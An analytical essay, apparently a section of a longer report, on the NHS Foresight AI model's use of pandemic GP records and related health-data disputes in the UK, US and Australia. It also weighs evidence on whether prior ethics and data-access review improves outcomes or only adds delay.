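Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists 29 datasets, including records of psychological therapy, mental health care and maternity care. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers, lists only eight datasets and about 8 billion events, so the team may have trained on a small part of the data it could access.

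One of the 29 datasets caused the dispute. It consisted of GP records that the health service had collected during the pandemic and had promised to use only for Covid purposes.

Foresight's authority came from an agreement between NHS England and a group of universities studying Covid and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute HDR UK, ran the group. The centre's own board approved individual projects, including Foresight in December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power, but NHS England says neither company had access to the data or the model.

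Patients could have found a plain summary on HDR UK's website if they had known to look there. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that NHS England's own register had one line from 2020 about the whole group and nothing describing an AI model. The complaint also explains that a Type 1 opt-out at the GP practice kept a patient's record out of the pandemic dataset, but the National Data Opt-Out did not, because of an exception for the pandemic.

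The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025. On 29 May the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. Within days, NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

The GPs complained that a promise had been broken and a check skipped, but they did not argue that every patient should have given consent. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Pulse (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*) that GPs had not known about the use, and that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, worried in RCGP (2025) about data "being used beyond its scope". She also spoke of what patients had "given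 permission for", although nobody had asked patients for permission to collect the pandemic data.

NHS England disputed the second part. In Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a spokesperson said that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed the data sharing agreement. medConfidential searched the group's minutes and found that it had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021 but never mentioned Foresight. Both accounts can be true, because the GPs' representatives had approved an arrangement for Covid research more than two years before anyone used it to approve a general medical model.

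### Whether Foresight was Covid research

The broken promise is harder to judge, because the researchers always described Foresight as a Covid project. In their register entry, they argue that the models built during the pandemic each predicted one narrow outcome, such as the risk of death for someone in hospital with Covid, and that a general model could help decide whom to vaccinate first and make predictions quickly in the next pandemic. They planned to test how well it predicted the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in 2023 and in the 30 days after a Covid infection. The pandemic also delayed diagnosis and treatment for many other conditions, so a study of its indirect effects can reasonably cover most of medicine.

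By this reasoning, however, nearly any disease after 2020 could count as an indirect effect. The register entry also promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and mentions screening and simulated clinical trials. Only the second of the three aims on Ellershaw's slides concerns Covid. The first is to show that the NHS can train AI on national data at scale, and the third is to stimulate debate about how it should use the data it collects.

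medConfidential calls Covid a "fig leaf" and says that the publicity barely mentioned the restriction until people complained. That seems too harsh on the researchers. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, a report on the launch, does say that the pilot was restricted to Covid research, and the slides repeat the restriction several times. The team also accepted that the model and its predictions had to stay in the secure environment under the same agreement, so any wider use would have needed new permission. They probably believed they were within the rules. But a GP who had supplied records for a health emergency could fairly feel misled on learning that the project was also a demonstration of national AI.

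The GDPR generally treats research as compatible with an organisation's original purpose for collecting the data, provided there are safeguards, so it doesn't settle the question. The restriction to Covid came from the government's 2020 directions and from what officials had told GPs.

It also matters whether the records were still personal data. A minister called them "anonymised" at the launch. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but left the dates of medical events unchanged. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children, whose combination of delivery dates is almost certainly unique and could be used to find the rest of her record. medConfidential says the ICO agrees that such data remain personal, which fits the ICO's published guidance on pseudonymised data.

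### The regulator's findings and the 2026 preprint

The ICO's report on Foresight does not appear to be public. The regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The fullest account of the ICO's findings comes from medConfidential, a critic of the project that was involved in the case. By that account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the use of the data, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed. The ICO also accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. But according to medConfidential, it also found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules.

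If this account is right, the ICO mainly decided who was responsible. It did not itself assess the GPs' main concern, which was whether training a general model was consistent with a promise to use the data only for Covid.

The researchers gave their own account in a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset. They had also generated predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes and calculated overall measures of accuracy. But they had not yet asked to export those results, which NHS staff must check before they leave the secure environment. The preprint therefore describes how Foresight was built and evaluated but does not include the results showing how well it predicts. The researchers say that using it in care would still require transparent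 governance, public engagement and rigorous testing in clinics.

medConfidential reads one sentence in the preprint as proof that HDR UK misled the regulator, because it tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. An address for enquiries is weak evidence of who makes the decision. The centre's power to approve projects through its own board is much better evidence, and the ICO presumably knew about that.

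The lack of exported results is more awkward for NHS England, whose case study states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". medConfidential argues that the team must either produce checked results, admit that the publicity had no basis or admit to breaking the rules. But the researchers may have based their hopes on an earlier Foresight, trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, which had forecast diagnoses and other events with some success in a study published in 2024. They could fairly hope that a national version would do the same, and their announcement, as the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH published it, mostly says what the model "could" do, which is a weaker claim than NHS England's.

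In late 2026 the project was still paused, about eighteen months after the GPs' email. medConfidential says nobody has submitted it to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data, which normally reviews such requests. The 2026 direction on pandemic GP records would not allow the project to restart, because it covers only people who have joined a study.

The pause wasted little computing time. The version on Ellershaw's slides had 243 million parameters and took four days to train on eight graphics processors, so the team could train a model of the same size without the GP records in less than a week if NHS England restored its access. That model would have much less information about illnesses that never bring people to hospital. The greater loss is that nobody outside the team knows whether a model trained on a whole country's records predicts better than a simpler one. Nobody has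 reported a leak, and medConfidential itself accepts that the model remains under NHS England's control.

In June 2025 NHS England stopped letting the centre's board approve projects and sent the pending proposals to the advisory group. According to medConfidential, the group declined to support most of them at first. Most needed a better case before they could go ahead, and the group still warned that any published results would have to come from work for Covid purposes. medConfidential also says that the centre approved more than 100 earlier projects in the same way, and in July 2025 medConfidential knew of no investigation into them.

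### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a patient's blood tests suggest sudden kidney damage. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula and was not trained on the records, though people often cite the case as one of AI training.

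The hospitals relied on implied consent, the rule that lets a doctor share a record with a colleague treating the same patient, since any patient would expect it. Few patients knew about DeepMind until *New Scientist* reported the scale of the deal in 2016. The National Data Guardian then objected that the hospitals had used the records to test an app rather than to treat the patients.

The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in July 2017, after a year's investigation, that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law". The headline implicates both parties, but the formal finding was against the hospitals, which were responsible for the data. The ICO found that patients would not have expected this use and that the hospitals had told them too little. It did not fine the hospitals,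 and they could keep using the app, but they had to establish a proper legal basis for any future tests, assess the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for compensation on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, alleging misuse of private information. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. In this kind of action everyone represented must have the same interest, so the judges considered only what was true of every patient. Some had perhaps been to the hospital once, for something minor that they had told other people about, and might have no claim worth more than a trivial sum. The action therefore failed for everyone, including patients whose files recorded an abortion or an overdose.

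The courts did not rule that the deal was lawful. Their decisions left patients with a regulator's finding in their favour but no practical way to get compensation, since hardly anyone would sue alone over one record. The hospitals were at fault because they lacked the authority they claimed, and secrecy made it worse. They could have tested the app on invented records, or on far fewer real ones, without asking anyone for consent.

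### Google and the University of Chicago

*Dinerstein v. Google* is closer to the X-ray project because it involved a company training models. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google the records of adult patients treated between 2010 and 2016. The records omitted names but included dates of care and free-text notes. Google used them to train models to predict events such as deaths in hospital and readmissions. The university received a lasting licence to use the models, and Google promised not to identify anyone.

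Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in 2015, sued the hospital and Google in 2019. He argued that the hospital had promised on its forms to follow privacy law and not to sell his records without permission, and that the licence amounted to payment. He also argued that Google could identify him by comparing the dates in his records with its data on the movements of people's phones. He did not rest his case on a general right to be asked for consent.

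A federal court dismissed Dinerstein's case against Google in 2020, mainly because he had not shown a loss that the law would compensate. In 2023 the appeals court ruled against him on the more basic ground that US federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and the court found that the fear that it might was not enough.

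The appeal court therefore never decided whether the hospital had broken its promise. Four years of litigation ended without payment or a ruling on whether receiving a licence to a model counts as selling records, a question that matters to hospitals negotiating similar deals. James, who objected to how records were used rather than to a leak, would probably fare no better in such a court than Dinerstein did.

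### I-MED and Harrison.ai

In Australia the dispute was about consent. Between 2020 and 2022 the radiology chain I-MED gave scans and reports to Annalise.ai, a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai that built a commercial tool for reading chest X-rays. The privacy regulator said the data covered fewer than 30 million imaging sessions. I-MED had not asked patients for consent or told them about this use, and most learned of it when the news site *Crikey* reported it in September 2024.

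I-MED's authority depended entirely on de-identification. Its staff used software to find text in the scans, blacked out writing near the edges, scrambled patient numbers and shifted dates. Some personal information remained in a very small number of cases. The contract barred Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone.

The I-MED case resembles the X-ray project more closely than the other cases do, and the company won. Once the regulator had accepted the de-identification in 2025, the lack of consent had no legal weight. I-MED still had a year of bad publicity, some of which it could have avoided by posting a notice in its waiting rooms.

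### Weill Cornell and the recording lawsuits

In 2026, Weill Cornell, a medical school in New York, disclosed that patient information had been used improperly in radiology AI research. US law already gives researchers several ways to use records without asking patients, so the likely fault in a case like this is that somebody didn't follow any of them and had no authority to use the records. A new consent form would not have prevented this unless the researchers had also followed the rules about who may open the files.

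Patients have sued US providers, including Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, over software that records consultations. These cases depend largely on wiretapping and privacy laws, under which consent to the recording can decide the outcome. The hospital could easily ask for consent because the patient or parent is sitting in front of the doctor. Old X-rays involve no recorded conversation, and the patients are no longer there to ask. A victory for the patients in these lawsuits would therefore have little bearing on the use of retrospective records, although a company that kept the recordings to train its next model would face questions about consent to both the recording and the training.

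### Opt-outs in England

Patients won very little from the courts in these disputes, but patients in England can also opt out. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports figures from a letter that James Frith, the minister for health innovation, sent to a parliamentary committee on 21 August 2026.

| Event | Effect on national opt-outs |
|---|---|
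| Plan to collect GP records for planning and research, 2021 | From below 1% to above 5% of the population |
| Announcement of the Federated Data Platform, 2023 | About 20,000 more |
| Four months to August 2026 | About 60,000 more |

The 2021 rise amounts to more than two million people. The latest rise is small by comparison, at about 0.1% of the population. At the 2026 pace, another four percentage points would take more than twelve years.

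Frith worries about mistrust of Palantir, the US company whose software runs the Federated Data Platform, and warns that the government's health plan may fail if patients stop sharing data. He attributes the latest rise in opt-outs to media interest rather than to anything the platform has done. But the sale listings for UK Biobank data and the publication of the Health Bill were also in the news at roughly the same time, and nobody has asked the 60,000 people why they opted out. The letter's figures, as Stanciuc reports them, don't show whether Foresight had any effect.

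The opt-out does not cover the Palantir platform, so people who opted out because of Palantir did not get what they wanted. Their opt-outs instead remove their records from studies that mostly had nothing to do with Palantir or Foresight.

Most of the people who opted out in the summer of 2021 seem never to have opted back in, even though the government shelved that year's plan before collecting any records. The opt-out rate was almost 5% at the end of June 2021 and about 5.6% five years later.

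## Whether prior review improves outcomes or only adds delay

The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre approved Foresight 17 months before the GPs complained, so approval did not prevent a dispute. Prior review could still be worthwhile if it stops useless projects or catches weak security. Many researchers say it mostly causes delay. They have good evidence of the delays, but hardly anyone has measured how much review benefits patients.

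### What each reviewer could prevent

The X-ray project could face three reviews. An ethics committee would ask whether the model is worth building and whether the hospitals may go ahead without consent. It could reject a project with too few images to train a useful model, because that project would put patients' records at risk without any benefit. A data access body would ask who wants the images, how many they need and where they will keep them. It might require the company to work in a secure data environment, so that there are fewer copies to leak. A data protection regulator, such as CNIL in France, would check that the project is lawful. Because it sees applications from the whole country, it can notice a mistake that many hospitals are making. It can also fine those who ignore its advice.

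Any of these reviews could also make patients more willing to share their records, if patients hear about them. Learning about safeguards helped persuade jurors in Manchester and York to support sharing records.

But the reviews overlap, since all three bodies ask about security. Once an ethics committee has made the company use a secure environment, the access body can't reduce the risk by demanding the same thing. A third review will usually prevent less harm than the first, although it may take just as long.

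### Waiting for data in the UK

The best-known account of these delays, Cathie Sudlow's *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024), found that getting data from NHS England often takes many months or even years. Three senior officials, including England's chief medical officer, commissioned the report from Sudlow, a neurologist who had earlier directed the centre that approved Foresight. One group needed two and a half years to link five national datasets for a study of congenital heart disease services. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the study, complain in *The road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2021) that they had to give different bodies the same information in different formats.

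The National Institute for Health and Care Research, the UK's largest funder of health research, also told Sudlow that 29 studies in just two of its programmes had waited several months or more for NHS England's data in a single financial year. Some needed funding extensions of up to two years. Another team won funding in December 2022 to study how surroundings such as polluted air and cold homes affect children, and agreed with officials on a way to link the data. In March 2024 NHS England told the team that this method was not possible. Six months later it paused the team's revised application because the project was complex and NHS England was short of resources.

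These cases come from frustrated researchers and funders, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait. They are also weak evidence against ethics committees, which hardly feature in them. Sudlow mainly blames a fragmented system, inconsistent readings of the law, and a merger after which NHS England lost many of the staff who handle data. The pause in the children's study was not due to a reviewer finding a danger to children.

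Researchers also faced delays when participants had consented. Everyone in UK Biobank had agreed, but at least 15 years after they joined, it still did not have linked GP records for every participant that could be used for the full range of research.

When researchers apply to use identifiable records without consent, the Health Research Authority aims to give a decision within about 60 days for applications that the full Confidentiality Advisory Group must discuss, and within about 30 days for those that closely resemble one the group has supported before. These are targets, counted from the date the application is complete. Even so, two months would be a small part of a two-and-a-half-year wait.

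Some projects are missing from figures on waiting times. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that some researchers give up, or never start, because of delays they have experienced or heard about.

### Finland before and after Findata

In 2019 Finland passed a law that added a reviewer, Findata, which grants permits for projects that combine records from several public bodies or use those of private clinics. Hospitals can still approve the use of their own records. TEHDAS's *Country visit Finland* (2023), a report by an EU project that interviewed 23 organisations, describes early waits of up to 14 months for Findata. By mid-2022 its decisions took three to four months on average, while researchers who needed data from only one holder got access in two to three months. In 2024 the median decision took 82 days and the fastest took ten, according to Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with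 most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary by a company that applies for such permits. After a decision, researchers also wait for staff to extract and combine the records.

In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) counted the permits that university hospitals granted for studies of existing records, to try to measure how much the law had reduced research. Before the law, the hospitals granted between 497 and 573 permits a year. Extending that trend gave an expected 587 for 2023. The hospitals granted 234 that year and Findata granted the equivalent of 78, for a total 47% lower than expected.

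That figure is probably too high. The forecast is above every yearly total from 2016 to 2019. The calculation also counts each Findata permit only once, although permits covered more than two hospitals on average. Counting each permit once per hospital, as a chart in the same paper does, would reduce the shortfall to 26–31%. Researchers may also have combined several studies into one application to reduce paperwork.

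A fall of a quarter is still large, and permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall similarly. In a 2021 survey that Brück and colleagues cite, 42% of 430 doctors said the difficulties had kept them from starting a study. But the law also introduced new fees and required researchers to use approved computing environments, all in Finland, so review may not be the main cause. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the lost studies or whether patients' records became safer.

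### Several reviews in a row

*The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* describes a pilot in which researchers requested data for one study from data holders in several countries. Approval and access took between one and 12 months. In France, two committees assessed the request one after the other, which significantly delayed approval and required weeks of work from the local team. In Croatia, a single board used an existing template and approved the study in under six months. The Finnish team already had the data from an earlier Covid project but needed a new authorisation to reuse them.

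The countries differed in many ways besides the number of committees, including their data and the changes they demanded. Some data holders released records for only a sample of their patients. That protects the patients left out, but a developer training a model on rare diseases might lose most of the useful cases.

### When committees judge the same project

In *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research* (2006), Lee Green and colleagues report seeking approval at 43 US veterans' clinics for one observational study of how clinics put treatment guidelines into practice. One committee exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Getting approval took about 4,680 hours of staff time, or roughly 109 per clinic. Twelve committees asked for changes that would have increased the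 risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams et al., 2003) describes how 31 committees reviewed the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. They rated the risk of the same procedures anywhere from minimal to high. Seven committees gave the study an expedited review, and 24 gave it a full one.

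These two studies may exaggerate the problem, because researchers who have an easy time with committees seldom write papers about it. Angell and colleagues avoided this bias in *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (2006) by choosing 18 British applications and having three committees review each one independently. The committees agreed on 11 and differed on seven. None of the three papers looks specifically at AI or at waivers for old records, where the term "impracticable" leaves even more room for disagreement.

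Review committees can reasonably reach different decisions if their patients differ, but the risk of a questionnaire hardly changes from one clinic to the next. When committees disagree about the same questionnaire study, some are either blocking harmless research or approving research they should have stopped. A company that can choose which hospitals to work with may also look for a lenient committee.

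### What review is known to change

Reviewers rarely refuse applications outright. Of Findata's 340 decisions in 2024, Quantify Research lists 114 new permits, 183 amendments to existing permits and 22 decisions on data requests. The other 21 (6%) presumably include the refusals. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers approve almost anything, or that researchers prepare carefully because they know someone will check.

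Changes to projects are better evidence that review has an effect. In a study of 141 letters from British ethics committees, Angell and colleagues found that about three quarters contained comments on the science. England's Advisory Group for Data returned most of the Data Science Centre's pending proposals for stronger justification. But a rewritten application doesn't necessarily lead to a safer or more useful project. Showing that review improves projects would require comparing the outcomes of reviewed projects with those of similar unreviewed ones.

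Hardly anyone has tested whether prior ethics review improves outcomes. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of US ethics committees. Most examined how the committees were organised, how long they took or how much they varied. Few looked at outcomes, and the review could not establish how well committees protect people. Nicholls and colleagues (2015) included 198 articles in a broader review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review*, and none reported a controlled trial of ethics review. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that officials examine how to measure the committees' effectiveness.

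Evidence is lacking partly because a trial would need so many projects. If 1% of records projects ended in a serious breach and review halved that rate, a trial that randomly assigned projects to full review or none would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Findata issued new permits in 2024, collecting enough projects would take more than 80 years. A trial could more easily measure more common problems, such as missing security measures or studies that never produce a result.

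### Places with lighter review

Some countries let certain projects skip a review that others must pass, which allows rough comparisons without a trial.

In France, a hospital can declare that its records studies comply with MR-004, one of CNIL's standard sets of rules, and then start work. Projects outside those rules normally need an opinion from a national expert committee, then CNIL's authorisation. CNIL has two months to decide and can extend this by another two. CNIL's *Infographie recherche en santé synthèse des formalités* (2024) also shows intermediate routes, in which some applicants declare compliance but still need the committee's opinion, and others need only a single check by the national health data platform.

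One way to test prior review is to follow one type of project before and after CNIL stops reviewing it individually. This is fairer than comparing complaints and breaches between projects that need authorisation and those that don't, because the projects that need it are the unusual ones. For example, MR-004 generally requires hospitals to inform patients individually, so the X-ray project would probably need authorisation because many of its patients have moved. Such projects might cause more trouble even if authorisation helped. CNIL recently created an opportunity for a before-and-after comparison by widening two of its other standards, which cover research that involves people directly. Projects could use the new versions from 23 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Update to the CNIL's reference methodologies MR-001 and MR-003*.

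In 2020, England's health secretary issued notices that required GPs and NHS bodies to share confidential records for work on the Covid pandemic. The notices replaced case-by-case permission to set confidentiality aside. Researchers soon had linked records for almost the whole population and used them to show how well the vaccines worked. Sudlow reports that the Covid uses of GP data caused no breaches of privacy or security. France kept its individual checks, and CNIL told the Assemblée nationale that it had dealt with nearly 170 requests to authorise research related to the crisis.

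This is the strongest evidence that much faster access can be safe, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Most researchers worked in secure environments, where staff checked the results before release, and bodies such as the Data Science Centre's board still approved projects. Officials also gave Covid work priority over almost everything else. A breach can go unnoticed, as UK Biobank's did until a tip-off. Some of the problems came later, in the dispute over Foresight.

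Since 2019, the HIPAA exemption has let many US hospital researchers skip the Common Rule's five findings. Comparing projects from before and after the change could help show whether review improves outcomes, but no national register lists exempt projects. Many institutions still have someone confirm that a project qualifies, and some may send it to a committee anyway. Any difference in outcomes might also come from better security software or larger datasets.

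*User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* reports that ethics committees were not directly involved in records projects in Finland and Denmark. Norway required separate ethics approval, but its health ministry has drafted a law that would drop this requirement for research that uses only registers. If the law passes, researchers could compare the numbers of complaints and abandoned studies before and after the change. Comparing Norway with Denmark today would be less reliable, because the two countries' registers and access bodies also differ.

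An ethics committee had placed the Dutch memory clinic study outside formal review, but the study still had to follow the hospital's rules, which excluded large language models. Kuipers and colleagues say their program may miss a symptom that a doctor describes in other words, such as apathy recorded as a loss of interest. Large language models might have caught more of these. The rules gave patients some protection but made the study somewhat less accurate, and nobody knows how large either effect was.

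### A break-even calculation

Even without good data, it is possible to work out how much harm a review would have to prevent. A review is worth its delay if:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > delay × chance that the model reaches care × yearly benefit

This example uses invented numbers for the X-ray project and measures benefits and harms in healthy years of life. The review takes six months. There is a 20% chance that hospitals will ever use the model, and if they do, patients gain 100 healthy years annually. The expected loss from the delay is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or ten healthy years. A leak would seriously distress 1% of the 70,000 patients, and each of them would lose a tenth of a healthy year, for a total of 70. To break even, the review must lower the chance of a leak by 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 5%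 to begin with.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Project | Cost of delay (healthy years) | Harm from a leak (healthy years) | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray project, six-month review | 10 | 70 | 14 |
| The same, with a two-month review | 3.3 | 70 | 4.8 |
| Six-month review, but a rival product already provides nine-tenths of the benefit | 1 | 70 | 1.4 |
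| Model trained on 70,000 patients' therapy notes, six-month review; a leak costs one patient in ten half a healthy year | 10 | 3,500 | 0.3 |

Only the delay is reasonably easy to measure, and it is easily exaggerated. If the hospitals need six months to clean the reports anyway, a review that runs at the same time adds no delay. Developers can estimate the chance that their model will reach care, but they have strong incentives to be optimistic, and the yearly benefit is unknown until someone tests the model in hospitals. Nobody has measured how much a leak of X-ray reports would hurt patients. How much review reduces the chance of harm matters most here, and it is the least known of these inputs.

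The formula also omits the possibility that researchers give up, as some Finnish doctors did, in which case patients lose all the benefit and not just six months of it. It also omits the possibility that a good reviewer might improve the model. If better advice on the design raised the chance of reaching care from 20% to 22%, and hospitals used the model for ten years, patients would gain 0.02 × 100 × 10, or 20 healthy years. That is twice what the delay would lose, even if the review prevented no leaks. A review that averted another mass opt-out like England's in 2021 would also help many later projects.

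People who think patients have a right to decide whether their records are used will object to this whole approach. They believe James was wronged even if nobody's health suffered, and the formula doesn't count that.

### Making review faster

Standard permits are the obvious way to reduce delays for routine work. A body such as CNIL sets the conditions once, and each project that meets them can start after a declaration. In the Netherlands, researchers may have to satisfy a separate committee for every data source. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* proposes that data holders publish their conditions in a common format that software can read. This would help with simple questions, such as whether companies may apply, but it wouldn't settle whether a project serves the public interest. A standard written for statistical studies also may not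 cover a trained model that leaves the secure environment.

Findata made more decisions on amendments than it granted new permits, and Brück and colleagues mention that even adding a researcher to a valid permit carries a fee. Some of these decisions could also be avoided if adding a trained colleague at the same hospital needed only a notification. Adding a company or a new purpose would still need a decision.

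Deadlines help if they cover the applicant's whole wait. Findata must decide on a permit within three months, but the period begins only once it has all the information it needs. An overworked official can therefore meet the deadline by asking for another document. In France, some requests count as approved if CNIL doesn't answer in time, which puts more pressure on the regulator but could let through a risky project that nobody has reviewed. It would be better to publish the time from first application to usable data, including the time applicants spend answering questions.

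A single shared review should save the most time where several committees now ask the same questions. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required a single committee to review a study that runs at several US sites. But a single office can become a bottleneck. Finland changed its law after complaints about such a bottleneck, according to *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a summary by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. Since 1 May 2026, researchers who need records from several public bodies have been able to apply either to Findata, the central permit office, or to each body separately. *Betänkande ShUB 15/2025 rd* (2025), a Finnish parliamentary committee's report on the bill, gives the aim as attracting researchers and companies while respecting privacy and national security. Seven months after the change, it is too early to tell whether permits have recovered.

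Finland's choice is worth watching because the European Health Data Space will give every member state a body much like Findata. The X-ray company would benefit from one shared decision. Hospitals could provide that without having one office review every project, by agreeing to accept the decision of whichever qualified committee reviews a project first.

### Checking afterwards

Audit avoids most of the delay because researchers start work first and inspectors visit some of them later. It can also find problems that an application form would not reveal. In December 2024 NHS England audited Our Future Health, a research programme that had received records on its volunteers, and found three fairly minor breaches of the data agreement. One was that the programme did not regularly check, on every system, whether staff with special access still needed it. Audit can also check whether promised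 benefits arrived, which few ethics committees learn. The auditors noticed that research promised for 2024 had not yet appeared, and later received links to publications.

The auditors rated the risk as low, and by September 2025 only one point was unresolved. The programme was well funded and its volunteers had all consented, so a small company with old hospital records might do worse.

Audits work only if people expect consequences. In 2022 the *BMJ* reported that earlier NHS audits had uncovered hundreds of breaches of data agreements and that most had gone unpunished. If a company saves £100,000 by skipping a safeguard and has a one in 20 chance of an audit that would catch it, the fine has to exceed £2 million before the company should expect to lose money. Losing access to the data for a few years may deter a university more than a fine would, and it takes no money from research.

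An audit after training can't undo a leak or easily remove a patient's data from a model. Audit alone therefore suits projects where a mistake would do little damage, such as a hospital studying its own coded X-rays in a locked system. It is a poor substitute for prior review when a company wants to take therapy notes off-site. Auditors could also supply some of the missing evidence by checking random samples of reviewed and self-declared projects and publishing how often each group broke the rules.

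### The Health Data Research Service

Sudlow recommended a national service for England with one system for access to health data, a protected budget and regularly published performance figures. In 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). The service is meant to give researchers a single secure route to NHS data and spare them repeated applications.

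HDRS has so far delivered projects but not that single route. Its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), published in December, describes the service as still "being built" and announces £7.2 million for 11 research projects, alongside 43 technology projects across the UK. One of the 11 will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' other health records, and another will compare children's treatment across 14 hospitals. These projects could produce useful methods for AI developers, and the linked scans resemble the data that the X-ray company wants.

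A technical link between hospitals won't shorten the wait if each hospital still makes its own decision about access. The children's environment study had funding and an agreed method, but waited on an organisation without the staff to process its application. HDRS could show whether it has fixed that by publishing how long applicants wait for usable data and counting both those who give up and those who succeed.
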